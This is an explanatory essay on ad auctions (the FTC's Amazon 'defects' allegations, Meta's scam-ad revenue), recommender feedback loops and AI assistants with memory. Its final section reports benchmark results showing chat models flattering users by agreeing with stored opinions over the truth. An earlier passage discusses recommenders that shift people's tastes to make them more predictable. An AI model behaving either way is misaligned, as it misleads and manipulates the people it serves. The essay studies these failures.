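In a shop, though, an unsold space usually does earn something, because an ordinary search result can go there. Suppose an ordinary result in one of these spaces leads to two extra sales per 1,000 showings, at a profit of $2.50 each. The space is then worth $5 without an ad, and the shop should sell only the first two spaces, even if it has no interest in anything but money. It should show an ad only if

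$$\text{ad revenue} > \text{profit from the sales it displaces}$$

Even this rule can favour the drone over the strap, because it counts a shopper's inconvenience only if she buys less as a result. If she scrolls past three bad ads and still buys her strap, the shop loses no money.

### Amazon's "defects"

In September 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, and a group of states sued Amazon. In a less redacted version of the complaint filed that November, the FTC (2023) alleges that Amazon compared ad revenue with lost sales in much this way and decided to show more irrelevant ads. The evidence is mostly internal documents that the FTC chose, and no court has ruled on whether the FTC's account is right.

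According to the complaint, Amazon's staff called an ad a "defect" if it had little or nothing to do with the shopper's search. Jeff Bezos, the founder and then chief executive, told senior executives in late 2014 to expand advertising greatly. About two years later, he allegedly ordered the advertising team to allow more irrelevant ads and told executives at a meeting to "accept more defects". One executive collected examples of the results. A search for a Seahawks T-shirt brought up an ad for a Lakers T-shirt, and the first ad in a search for water bottles was for buck urine, which hunters use to attract deer.

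Any system that handles billions of searches will produce a few strange results, so the examples matter less than the alleged calculation behind them. The FTC quotes an internal study which found that showing more ads made shoppers less likely to buy and more likely to abandon a search. The research team concluded that ad revenue "vastly outweighed" these harms in the short term. Experiments allegedly showed that Amazon's total profit rose even when the share of defects also rose. Both numbers are redacted in the public complaint, so readers can't tell how much profit Amazon gained for each additional bad ad.

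Amazon then allegedly built a "cost of defect" into its auction. The complaint doesn't give the formula, but the simplest version would be

$$\text{score} = \text{bid} \times P(\text{click}) - \text{cost of defect}$$

If 1,000 showings of the drone ad cost the shop $1 in lost sales, the ad's score falls from $8 to $7 and it still beats the strap. If they cost $3, the strap wins. The FTC presents this change as a way to make the most money from the auctions, and it may well have been. But it should lead to fewer irrelevant ads than an auction that ignores irrelevance.

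With a cost of defect, an advertiser can still get an irrelevant ad onto the page by bidding enough. A fixed limit on relevance would prevent this. If the shop required at least a 1% chance of a click, no bid would get the drone seller's ad onto the page. The FTC alleges that Amazon considered such limits, which it called guardrails, and consistently rejected them. It also alleges that senior executives gave "clear guidance" that search relevance should not constrain advertising.

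Amazon rejects this account. Its spokesperson Tim Doyle called the FTC's narrative "grossly misleading and taken out of context" and said customers' feedback on shopping there was consistently positive (Ivanova, 2023, *Amazon designed its algorithm at Jeff Bezos’s urging*). In its 2026 statement, which answers a later lawsuit about its ad prices, Amazon adds that employees use email to try out ideas they may later drop, so a single message does not show what the company decided. That is a fair warning about single quotations, but it is less persuasive against experiments and a change to the auction, if the FTC can prove them.

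Amazon's better argument is that a loosely related ad can help. Its early search results favoured products that already had many sales and reviews, which made new products hard to find. People who searched for phone cables kept seeing the same cables until ads introduced them to portable chargers. The FTC counts an ad as a defect even if it is "tangentially relevant" to the search, and a portable charger in a search for cables might qualify. The number of defects therefore overstates the number of useless ads, although some ads, such as the one for buck urine, are hard to defend this way.

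In 2024 Judge John Chun let the case go ahead but threw out a few of the states' claims, according to Fortune (2024). He later moved the trial from October 2026 to 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025), and he will decide the case without a jury. Both sides answered each other's pretrial motions on 25 November 2026, and their replies are due on 23 December, as Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing*. The March date is in dispute because Amazon faces several trials in 2027 and a delay to one may push back the others, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

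The trial may not settle whether the allegations about defects are true. The FTC mainly claims that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and pushes them to use its delivery service. The FTC cites the irrelevant ads as evidence that Amazon is powerful enough to make its shop worse without losing customers, but the judge could decide the case on other evidence.

In the later lawsuit, from August 2026, the FTC and 22 states allege that Amazon told advertisers the winner would pay about a cent more than the next bidder, but secretly added a surcharge. By 2024, they say, Sponsored Products advertisers were paying their full bid about 80% of the time. Such a surcharge makes a high bid on an irrelevant search more profitable for the shop. In the example, the drone seller would pay $2.00 per click instead of $1.50, and the shop would earn $8 per 1,000 showings instead of $6.

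Amazon replies that the extra amount reflects the real value of the space, that nobody pays more than they bid, and that advertisers saved over $8 billion from 2021 to 2025 because it didn't rank ads by bid alone. The FTC's and Amazon's calculations could both be correct, because they use different baselines. PPC Land (2026) points out that the FTC compares what advertisers paid with the price the same auction had produced before the surcharge, whereas Amazon compares it with the price in an auction that ignores relevance.

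### Why scam victims see more scams

A shopper who sees an ad for a drone instead of a strap loses a second or two. Other useless ads cost people their savings, and ad auctions can also favour them.

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In another document, Meta estimated that people saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud. People who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because Meta's software chooses ads to suit a person's interests.

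The software makes this connection because a click doesn't record what the person believed. Someone who clicks on a fake investment ad thinks it is real, and their click is recorded the same way as a click by someone who has found a good savings account.

Suppose a fake investment firm bids $1 per click. About 1% of people click on its ad, compared with 5% of those who have clicked on a similar ad before. The best honest ad for the same space is worth 2 cents per showing. The scam ad is worth 1 cent per showing for most people, so it loses, but it is worth 5 cents for those who clicked before, so it wins. The click predictions are correct, and the auction shows the scam to the people who are easiest to deceive, even though it uses no information about deception.

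Training the system on sales instead of clicks wouldn't help, because a payment to a fraudster is also a conversion. The signal that something went wrong is a complaint, which comes much later if it comes at all. Complaints also have to get through. According to a 2023 document, people on Facebook and Instagram were sending Meta about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. (Those reports were about messages, not ads.)

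Meta does try to identify dishonest advertisers. Its software estimates the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud, but Meta bans the advertiser only if that chance is at least 95%. What does such a high threshold imply? Let *H* be the harm from leaving a fraudster alone and *V* the loss from banning an honest business. If *q* is the chance of fraud, a ban does more good than harm when

$$q\,H > (1-q)\,V$$

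At *q* = 95%, the two sides are equal if *V* is 19 times *H*. A company that chose its threshold this way would be treating the loss of one honest advertiser as equal to keeping 19 fraudsters. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudsters, the company would ban none of them, and about 90 fraudsters would keep advertising.

The comparison is a little harsh, because Meta does charge those advertisers more, through what the documents call penalty bids. Reuters doesn't give the formula, but if Meta cut a suspect's score by a third, a scam ad worth $10 per 1,000 showings would count as $6.67 and still beat an honest ad worth $6. The scammer would have to pay $9 to win, instead of $6. If Meta cut the score by half, the scam ad would count as $5 and lose.

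A mild penalty therefore brings in more money from each scam ad that keeps running, while a severe one removes the ad. Scammers who make the most money per click can best afford the charge, so their ads will tend to be the ones that remain. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and total ad revenue fell slightly. If so, Meta wasn't using the penalty to make money overall.

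The documents on revenue are harder to dismiss. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Its manager wrote of "specific revenue guardrails", whereas the guardrails under discussion at Amazon would have protected shoppers. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a projection and was not a hard limit.

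In a second article, Horwitz and Engen Tham reported that scams and other banned ads made up 19% of Meta's revenue in China. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. In May 2025, an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind many of these ads, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the team was always temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But the fall to 9% shows that Meta could find many of these ads with a dedicated team.

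Meta says the documents give a selective picture. Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. Another spokesperson told Marketing Brew (2025) that the documents focus on how Meta measured the problem and leave out much of what it did about it. Meta also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. The fall is encouraging, although people may also stop reporting ads when nothing happens. The 134 million can't be compared with the 15 billion, because one ad can appear thousands of times.

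### Learning to ignore ads

So far the only costs to the platform have been immediate ones. Bad ads can also cost it money later, because people remember them.

Some of the harm from showing ads is immediate. *Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (2023) reports that going from no ads to two in each batch of posts in a feed increased ad clicks and short-term revenue but made users less satisfied. Moving a single ad from sixth place to second had similar effects. Users were also more likely to leave the feed right after an ad, though some of them would have left around then anyway.

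Useless ads also do slower damage, because people who keep seeing them learn to skip ads, including good ones. Advertisers call this ad blindness. Suppose a search page has two good ads, each with a 3% chance of a click, and the company adds a poor one with a 1% chance. Clicks per 100 searches rise from six to seven. If every click earns the same, a two-week trial will show 17% more revenue. But if people become a fifth less likely to click on any ad over the next few months, the page will get 5.6 clicks per 100 searches, fewer than it had with two ads. The third ad raises revenue only if that drop stays below a seventh, about 14%.

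An ordinary trial can't separate this learning from the immediate effect of the extra ad. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), working at Google, separated the two by showing two groups of searchers different ads for a period, then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned.

"Focusing on the Long-term: It's Good for Users and Business" found that people became more willing to click on ads after seeing or clicking on good ones, and less willing after bad ones. An ad's quality included the quality of the page it led to. Google responded by giving quality more weight in its search auction and by halving the ad load on mobile search. It didn't have to sacrifice profit for its users' sake, because Google itself lost clicks when bad ads put people off. That decision was made over a decade ago, though,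 so it doesn't show how many ads Google finds profitable now.

In *The Economic and Cognitive Costs of Annoying Display Advertisements*, Goldstein, Suri and colleagues (2014) estimated the cost of losing users to annoying ads. They paid people to sort emails and let them stop whenever they liked. Some people saw annoying ads while they worked, some saw milder ones and some saw none. The researchers also varied the pay, so they could calculate how much extra money it took to keep people working despite the annoying ads. They concluded that a website can plausibly lose more from such ads than it earns. However, an annoying ad is not the same as an irrelevant one, and people may put up with more from a site they like than from a dull task.

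### Who bears the cost?

Google had an unusually strong reason to care about ad blindness, because many people see a large share of their search ads on Google. Suppose 1,000 showings of a bad ad earn a company *r* now and destroy future revenue of *L*, counted across all companies. If a share *s* of that loss falls on the company itself, showing the ad is profitable when

$$r > s\,L$$

Suppose an irrelevant ad earns $6 now but reduces future ad revenue across all sites by $10, because it teaches people to ignore ads. A search engine that bears 90% of that loss would lose $9 later, so it should leave the ad out. A small news site might bear only 5%, because its readers see most of their ads elsewhere. It would lose 50 cents to earn $6, so it should show the ad. If a thousand small sites reason this way, they can teach everyone to ignore ads, even though each site's decision makes sense for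 that site.

Competition also discourages irrelevant ads, because a company that annoys people loses their business if they can easily move to a better site. The FTC argues that Amazon escaped this pressure. It says Amazon made its search results worse without losing meaningful numbers of shoppers to rivals, while its sales kept growing at double-digit rates. The FTC concludes that a company that can do this profitably must have monopoly power.

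Another possible explanation for the growth is that shoppers find the ads a minor nuisance and stay for the prices and fast delivery. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing whether shoppers had somewhere comparable to go, which is one of the main points the two sides dispute. The advertising business has not visibly suffered. It took in $1 billion in the United States in 2015, according to the FTC, and PPC Land reports worldwide revenue of $19.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 alone.

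The people who decide whether to show the ad also have to notice its cost. An advertising team sees the $6 in its own results within days. The $10 cost appears over months as slightly fewer purchases in another team's results, and that team may blame a bad season. When Amazon's advertising team got control of a tool that set how many spaces on a search page went to ads, an executive quoted by the FTC compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse.

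For scams, most of the loss falls on the victims, who can't make the platform cover it. A government can change that with large enough fines. According to one of the documents that Reuters saw, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to another, from November 2024, the legally riskier scam ads brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost. At that rate, Meta would earn back a $1 billion fine in about 52 days. The same document recorded that Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, which Stone said was not the company's policy.

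## When does personalisation become too narrow?

Suppose someone searches YouTube for Taylor Swift and then returns to the home page. The next video they watch will probably be one from the search results, so a model trained to predict the next video will fill the home page with those results. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) gives this as an extreme example and reports that such a home page performs very poorly.

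A recommender can correctly predict that a person will watch videos from their latest search, but recommending them adds little because the person has just seen them in the results and knows how to find them again. YouTube's engineers improved the recommendations by giving the model the words of a person's past searches without their order, so it couldn't simply copy the results of the latest search.

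This is a case of over-personalisation, the use of personal information in a way that makes the result worse for the person. Here the system fits the person's record too closely. (Over-personalisation can also mean applying facts where they don't matter, a particular risk for AI assistants with memory.)

In 2019 YouTube acknowledged complaints from people who had watched one snickerdoodle recipe and then got endless cookie videos. A writer for Android Authority had the same problem after using a video to restore a pair of boots. The writer had replayed the video several times to follow the instructions, and those replays could easily look like enthusiasm in a viewing record.

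YouTube said that it now drew on a wider set of topics, and that its home page recommended more than 200 million different videos a day. That total is a poor measure of the variety on any one person's home page. It could still be 200 million if a million people each got 200 videos on a single subject.

### How a feedback loop works

A repetitive page also affects what the system learns next:

1. The system predicts what a person will respond to and shows the items with the highest scores.
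2. The person responds to some of them, and has no chance to respond to anything else.
3. The system records these responses.
4. It retrains on the new records and returns to step 1.

Suppose the woman with the camera likes photography and cooking videos equally, and would click on 40% of either. In the first week, a feed shows her 50 of each. By chance, she clicks on 22 photography videos and 18 cooking videos. The system divides the next week's 100 places in proportion to the square of each topic's clicks, 484 to 324, so photography gets 60 places and cooking gets 40. From then on, she clicks on exactly 40% of each.

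| Week | Photography shown | Cooking shown | Photography clicks | Cooking clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 22 | 18 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | 69 | 31 | 28 | 12 |
| 4 | 83 | 17 | 33 | 7 |
| 5 | 96 | 4 | 38 | 2 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

By the sixth week, the recommender has removed cooking from the user's feed because of four extra clicks in the first week, although her tastes never changed. She still clicks 40 times a week, so the platform's engagement figures don't show a problem.

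The gap grows because the squaring gives the leading topic more than its share of the places. If the system divided the places in proportion to clicks, the split would stay at 55 to 45 on average. A feed that shows only the highest-scoring items also tends to give the leading topic more than its share.

Dividing clicks by showings works in week 2, when 24 out of 60 and 16 out of 40 both come to 40%, but it becomes unreliable when the system shows few videos on a topic. In week 5 she sees only four cooking videos, and there is a 13% chance that she clicks on none of them. The system would then record a click rate of zero for cooking. If it stopped showing cooking videos as a result, it would never collect the evidence needed to correct that rate.

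### What happens in simulations

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this loop with 100 users. In each round, every user picked one item and ten new items arrived. Users judged items by their own tastes but favoured those near the top of the list, so they picked the tenth item over the first only if it was more than six times as attractive.

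The researchers measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped and compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations, which rank items by each user's true benefit. When a system trained only once, users became slightly too alike and then recovered. When it retrained every round, they kept growing more alike without benefiting more. The users who benefited least also tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

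People's tastes are fixed in this model, so the loop changes only what they do. The model also measures how alike people become, rather than how narrow each person's choices are. A hundred people who all watch the same 50 very varied films are alike, but each of them still watches a wide range of films.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change too. In their simplest model, an interest that the system keeps feeding develops like this:

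$$\text{next interest} = (1+k) \times \text{current interest} + b$$

If *b* = 0, an interest that starts at 1 and grows by a tenth with each exposure (*k* = 0.1) reaches 2.6 after 10 rounds and 117 after 50. If repetition is boring and *k* = −0.1, the interest falls to 0.35 after 10 rounds and continues towards zero.

They also proved a more general result that allows for chance. Suppose the system keeps showing an item forever, and no single showing can change the person's interest by more than a fixed amount. Suppose too that a strong interest grows on average by at least some minimum at each step, and a strong dislike deepens by at least as much. Then the interest is certain to run away in one direction or the other. (With weaker conditions, it will still pass any limit you name, but it may come back.)

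Jiang and colleagues simulated a recommender system that showed a user five of 100 items at a time. Every method of choosing items except random choice quickly narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items. But the researchers had given the simulated user tastes that were bound to become more and more extreme. The simulation compares how fast different systems make this happen. It can't show whether real people have such tastes, and someone who gets bored easily would not.

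In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, starting from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They simulated two years of further choices with eight kinds of recommender, each retrained monthly. They varied how often the simulated users took a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves, from never to always.

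After two years, people who relied more on recommendations generally had more evenly spread choices than those who relied on them less, especially in music. But everyone's choices became more repetitive over time, whichever recommender they had. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the same decline is reported at every level of reliance, including zero. A simulated person who never took a recommendation still picked from a set in which 40% of the items came from their own past favourites, so repeats would build up anyway. The simulation is better evidence that recommenders concentrate purchases across the group as a whole. With one recommender on the Amazon data, greater reliance raised purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

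### What happens to real users

*Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen et al., 2014) found that the film site MovieLens recommended a slightly narrower range of films to users over time, and that users' own choices narrowed as well. But the choices of users who followed the recommendations narrowed less than those of users who ignored them. The two groups were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed to begin with, but this is still the opposite of what you would expect if the recommender were the main cause.

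The clearest evidence of a recommender narrowing people's choices comes from a randomized trial at Spotify. Holtz and colleagues (2020) gave some listeners podcast recommendations based on their own listening and gave others a list of popular podcasts. The personal recommendations raised podcast listening by about 29%, but reduced the variety of what each person listened to by about 11%. These listeners weren't obviously worse off, since someone who discovers three history podcasts and listens to nothing else may be very happy with them.

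Research on politics mostly points the other way. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which people's own choices did more than the ranking to limit the opposing views they saw. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a large 2023 experiment that found no short-term effect on political attitudes. (Attitudes can stay the same even if someone's reading becomes narrower, so this result is only indirect evidence.)

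Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited a mobile news app's records from January to June 2026. The largest subject made up 37% of the recommendations and 69% of the clicks. At first sight, readers chose a narrow range of subjects from the varied selection they were offered.

Part of that gap arises because someone who clicks on three articles can cover at most three subjects, while a list of 60 recommendations can easily cover a dozen. Park therefore compared each person's clicks with an equally large random sample of their recommendations. Most of the gap then disappeared on a measure of how evenly the articles were spread across subjects. But among the 251 users with the most complete records, clicks were still more concentrated. The share of clicks going to a person's main subject was 6.9 percentage points higher than that subject's share of the matched recommendations.

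The recommendation list could not have caused most of this narrowness directly. On days when people had a list, only 11.3% of their clicks were on articles in it. The figure would have been 9.1% if each list had been drawn at random from all the articles recommended to anyone that day. About 65% of all clicks came through the app's headline sections. However, the audit covers subjects such as politics and sport rather than viewpoints, so a person could read widely by this measure and still see only one side of every argument.

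None of these studies shows a system failing to learn about a user's taste because it never tested for it. Luo, Yao and Zhang may have found such a case by accident in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised the clips' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users. Once a user had received one clip, the boost stopped for that user.

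The researchers followed 200,000 users, half of them from the boosted group. During the campaign, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think that the app had been showing some people too few celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little evidence that they liked these videos, so it kept recommending few. When people watched the bedtime clips, the app gained that evidence and went on recommending more celebrity videos after the boost had ended. This is the reverse of the cooking example, because a neglected topic returned to the feed.

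About 18% of the boosted group received a clip, compared with 2% of the others. If the 14.75% is an average over the whole group, the effect on people who saw a clip only because of the boost would have to be about six times as large. That would be surprising for one video of under 30 seconds, although these people were probably also the heaviest night-time users. The randomization is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the reason for the increase is less certain.

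### Could a system change what you want?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system that maximises clicks can get more of them either by learning what people like or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Changing people is more worrying than misjudging them or reinforcing their habits, the problems discussed so far. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views may be especially predictable.

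A system can change someone's interests without being intended to. Suppose the woman clicks on 50% of a varied mix of videos. She clicks on only 40% of videos about feuds between camera brands at first, but each one she sees makes her two percentage points more likely to click on the next, up to 80%. A system that maximises only the next click will always show her the mix. But over 100 videos, the mix gets 50 clicks and the feuds get about 76. The totals are equal after 11 videos, so a system that maximises clicks over any longer run should choose the feuds.

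Jiang and colleagues' simulation included one system that was given the user's exact current interests and showed the five items that interested the user most. Another ignored current interests and showed the five items whose appeal would grow fastest with exposure. This second system got the most engagement in the long run and also changed the user's interests the most.

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed in small artificial environments that the argument can also apply to systems that only predict the next click, if there is a further round of selection on top of the training. If a company runs 20 versions of its recommender for three months and keeps the one with the most engagement, a version that happens to make its users more predictable has an advantage, even though every version learned only to predict clicks.

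Some changes in taste are harmless. If a music app plays someone jazz until they love it, their click rate rises just as it did with the camera feuds, so the rise doesn't show whether the change was harmful. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) proposes comparing the change with how the person's tastes would have developed without the system. In the paper's simulations, a recommender that avoided moving tastes too far from that baseline still got users to engage. Estimating the baseline for a real person would be much harder.

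The evidence for this argument comes from simulated users whose tastes the researchers had designed to be changeable. Nobody can observe real users' tastes directly, a limitation that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. In the bedtime experiment, for example, people may have watched more celebrity videos afterwards because the app had detected a taste they already had, or because the clips had given them a new one. Viewing records would look much the same in either case.

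### Diversity and exploration

A feed is too narrow if it leaves out something the person would value more than what it shows. Some people want only photography, so a feed limited to photography isn't too narrow for them. A system can't determine whether a feed is too narrow from responses to its own recommendations alone.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* describes one way to get other evidence. YouTube trained its model on everything people watched, including videos embedded on other websites, instead of only on videos it had recommended. If the woman finds a cooking video through a friend's blog, the system can learn from that even if it had stopped recommending cooking. The engineers did this because it would otherwise have been very hard for new videos to get recommended.

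A system can also explore, which means showing items it is unsure about in order to learn from the response. One standard method, which Jiang and colleagues included in their tests, adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{showings}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\left(1 + t(\ln t)^2\right)}{\text{showings}}}$$

Here *t* is the number of rounds so far. Suppose that after 100 rounds, with one video shown in each, photography has 38 clicks from 96 showings and cooking has none from four. Adding the bonus to the click rate gives photography 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 and cooking 0 + 1.96 = 1.96. The system shows cooking next, even though she has never clicked on it, because four showings are too few to judge by. If she keeps ignoring cooking, its bonus shrinks and the system returns to photography.

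Diversity is a simpler remedy that doesn't require the system to learn anything. A designer can limit how many places in the list one topic gets, or lower a video's score for each similar one ranked above it. The cookie viewer then gets one or two cookie videos instead of ten.

Both remedies usually reduce clicks at first. Suppose the feed gives ten of its 100 weekly places to unfamiliar topics, which the woman clicks on half as often as photography. Her weekly clicks fall from 40 to 38. If after ten weeks the system finds a subject that she clicks on 60% of the time and gives it half of the feed, her weekly clicks rise to 48, and within three weeks the extra clicks make up for the 20 she didn't make earlier. But a company that tested the feed for only two weeks would have seen the 5% loss without the later gain, and might have dropped the change.

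Exploration can also make things worse. Luo and colleagues' campaign made the feed more appealing at a time when users were supposed to be asleep. When Jiang and colleagues added a little randomness to the system that knew the user's interests exactly, those interests ran away faster, because the system found items that were more habit-forming than those it had been showing. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed this down. The best protection in their simulations was continuous exploration with a steady supply of new items, so that the system didn't have to keep showing the same ones.

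Another option is to let people widen the feed themselves. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), by researchers at LinkedIn, tested a news recommender that showed people which political leanings and topics it had inferred and let them change these. More people realized that they were in a filter bubble, a selection of news that reinforces what they already believe. Most then chose less extreme news, but some chose more extreme. Many who moved from the left or right to the centre ended up with less political variety than before, because their feeds were now full of centrist articles.

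### Ads that seem to know too much

Ads that closely match someone's record can also put them off by revealing how much a company knows. In *Online Display Advertising*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) used a large field experiment to study ads that matched the website they appeared on and ads that were hard to ignore, such as pop-ups. Each feature alone made people more inclined to buy, but ads with both did worse than ads with only one. The loss was greatest among people who had refused to state their income and for products that people prefer to keep private. Goldfarb and Tucker interpret this as a sign that an intrusive ad makes people notice the targeting and wonder about the motive.

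People seem to respond better to personalised ads when they feel in control of their information. In *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (2014), Tucker analysed a charity's ads on a social network, some of which mentioned personal details that people had posted. Halfway through the trial, the network gave users more control over their information. People then became nearly twice as likely to click on the ads that mentioned personal details, although advertisers were using the same data as before. Click rates did not change for ads where the data was used only to choose who saw them, which makes it less likely that people had simply started clicking on more ads overall.

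Given these results, a company can either use less information or hide that it uses it. Target hid it, according to Duhigg's 2012 article about the company's pregnancy predictions. An executive told him that some women reacted badly to a booklet full of baby products, so Target began to mix in products it was sure they didn't want. It put a lawnmower next to the nappies, which made the baby ads seem to be there by chance. The woman who got the booklet would have seen the lawnmower as an ordinary mistake.

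## Do AI assistants with memory make the same mistakes?

People usually tell an AI assistant what they want, while a shop has to guess, so an assistant should make fewer errors of this kind. But many assistants now have a memory that adds facts from earlier conversations to each new request. Those facts can be out of date, wrong about the person's motives, or irrelevant.

### How does a chatbot's memory work?

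A chatbot's replies come from a large language model, a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. The model itself keeps nothing when a conversation ends, so the software around it has to supply the memory. Suppose the woman with the camera asks an assistant which lens to take on holiday:

1. A model reads the conversation and writes down facts worth keeping, such as "User enjoys photography."
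2. The software stores these sentences under her account.
3. When she asks a new question, the software either takes all the stored sentences or searches for those closest in meaning to the question.
4. It puts the chosen sentences in front of her question, and the model reads everything as one text.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can store facts after each message, while Claude stores them at the end of a session, and that popular assistants usually insert the whole list of stored facts. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* explains that a person's emails and photos often far exceed the million tokens (words or parts of words) that its Gemini 3 model can read at once, so Gemini selects and condenses the pieces that seem appropriate, which Google calls "context packing".

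AI assistants with memory can make some of the same mistakes. Google's *Personal Intelligence* warns that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that you love golf, when you were there only because you love your son. The photos are a misattributed signal, like the baby book bought for a friend. Google also warns that Gemini can struggle with changes such as a divorce, which turns facts that were once accurate into stale signals. Correcting Gemini is easier than correcting TiVo with its thumbs-down button, because you can tell Gemini that you don't like golf.

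When a shop's recommender misjudges an interest, it wastes a place in a list, but a language model can work the misjudged interest into its answer. Google calls this "tunnel vision", and MediaPost gives the example of a love of coffee shops affecting the response to a request to plan a trip to Australia. A memory can also contain an opinion, and the model may start agreeing with it, which a shop's recommender can't do because it only ranks products.

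### How often do memories intrude?

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions for 20 users, whose histories came from a collection of long dialogues. One user often talks about cooking, food blogs and kitchen tools, then asks about the differences between HTTP and HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages. An answer that brings in cooking loses points.

The questions test for irrelevance, repetition (giving nearly the same answer to different questions about an interest) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). Hu and colleagues tested six language models without memory and with each of four memory systems. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o-mini, and 100 is the best possible. "Bait" questions seem related to the user's interests but aren't about them. The overall score also includes sycophancy, and the last column comes from LoCoMo,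 a separate test of how well the system recalls facts.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Bait questions | Variety of answers | Overall | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 83.1 | – |
| RAG (simple search) | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

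Across the models, memory lowered the overall score by between 26% and 61%. These figures overstate the harm, because a model without memory has no personal facts to insert and is bound to score almost 100 on unrelated questions, and because the test gives no credit for personal answers that help. The comparison between memory systems is more informative. MEMOS recalls far more than simple search and also inserts more personal facts into unrelated answers, which suggests a trade-off. But Mem0 recalled hardly anything correctly and still lost about half the score on unrelated questions, so these intrusions aren't just a side effect of good recall.

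A harder problem is deciding how much a preference should count. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called RPEval that tests this decision. In its example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep, and the assistant should ignore the preference. In other cases, the assistant should use the preference alongside more general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. The final test set has 953 request-preference pairs, and the table shows how often people and models chose correctly.

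| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models did this badly even though they were instructed to consider whether the preference applied. When they wrote full answers, they rarely overlooked a relevant preference. Much more often, they restricted the answer to the preference or added material about it that the user didn't need.

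Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The table doesn't support this well, since the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the worst result. The results fit the claim better when a request comes with three to eight preferences, all irrelevant. Qwen2.5-7B then rejected every preference in 12% of cases and GPT-5 in none, while people did so in 75%. But four models are too few to establish a trend.

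PersistBench covers more models. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models questions, each with a list of about ten memories. Two hundred cases tested whether models would wrongly use facts from one area of the user's life in another, such as mentioning the user's education in a medical answer. Another 200 tested for sycophancy, and 100 included a memory that the model should use. The table shows failure rates for some of the models.

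| Model | Leaked an irrelevant memory | Sycophancy | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

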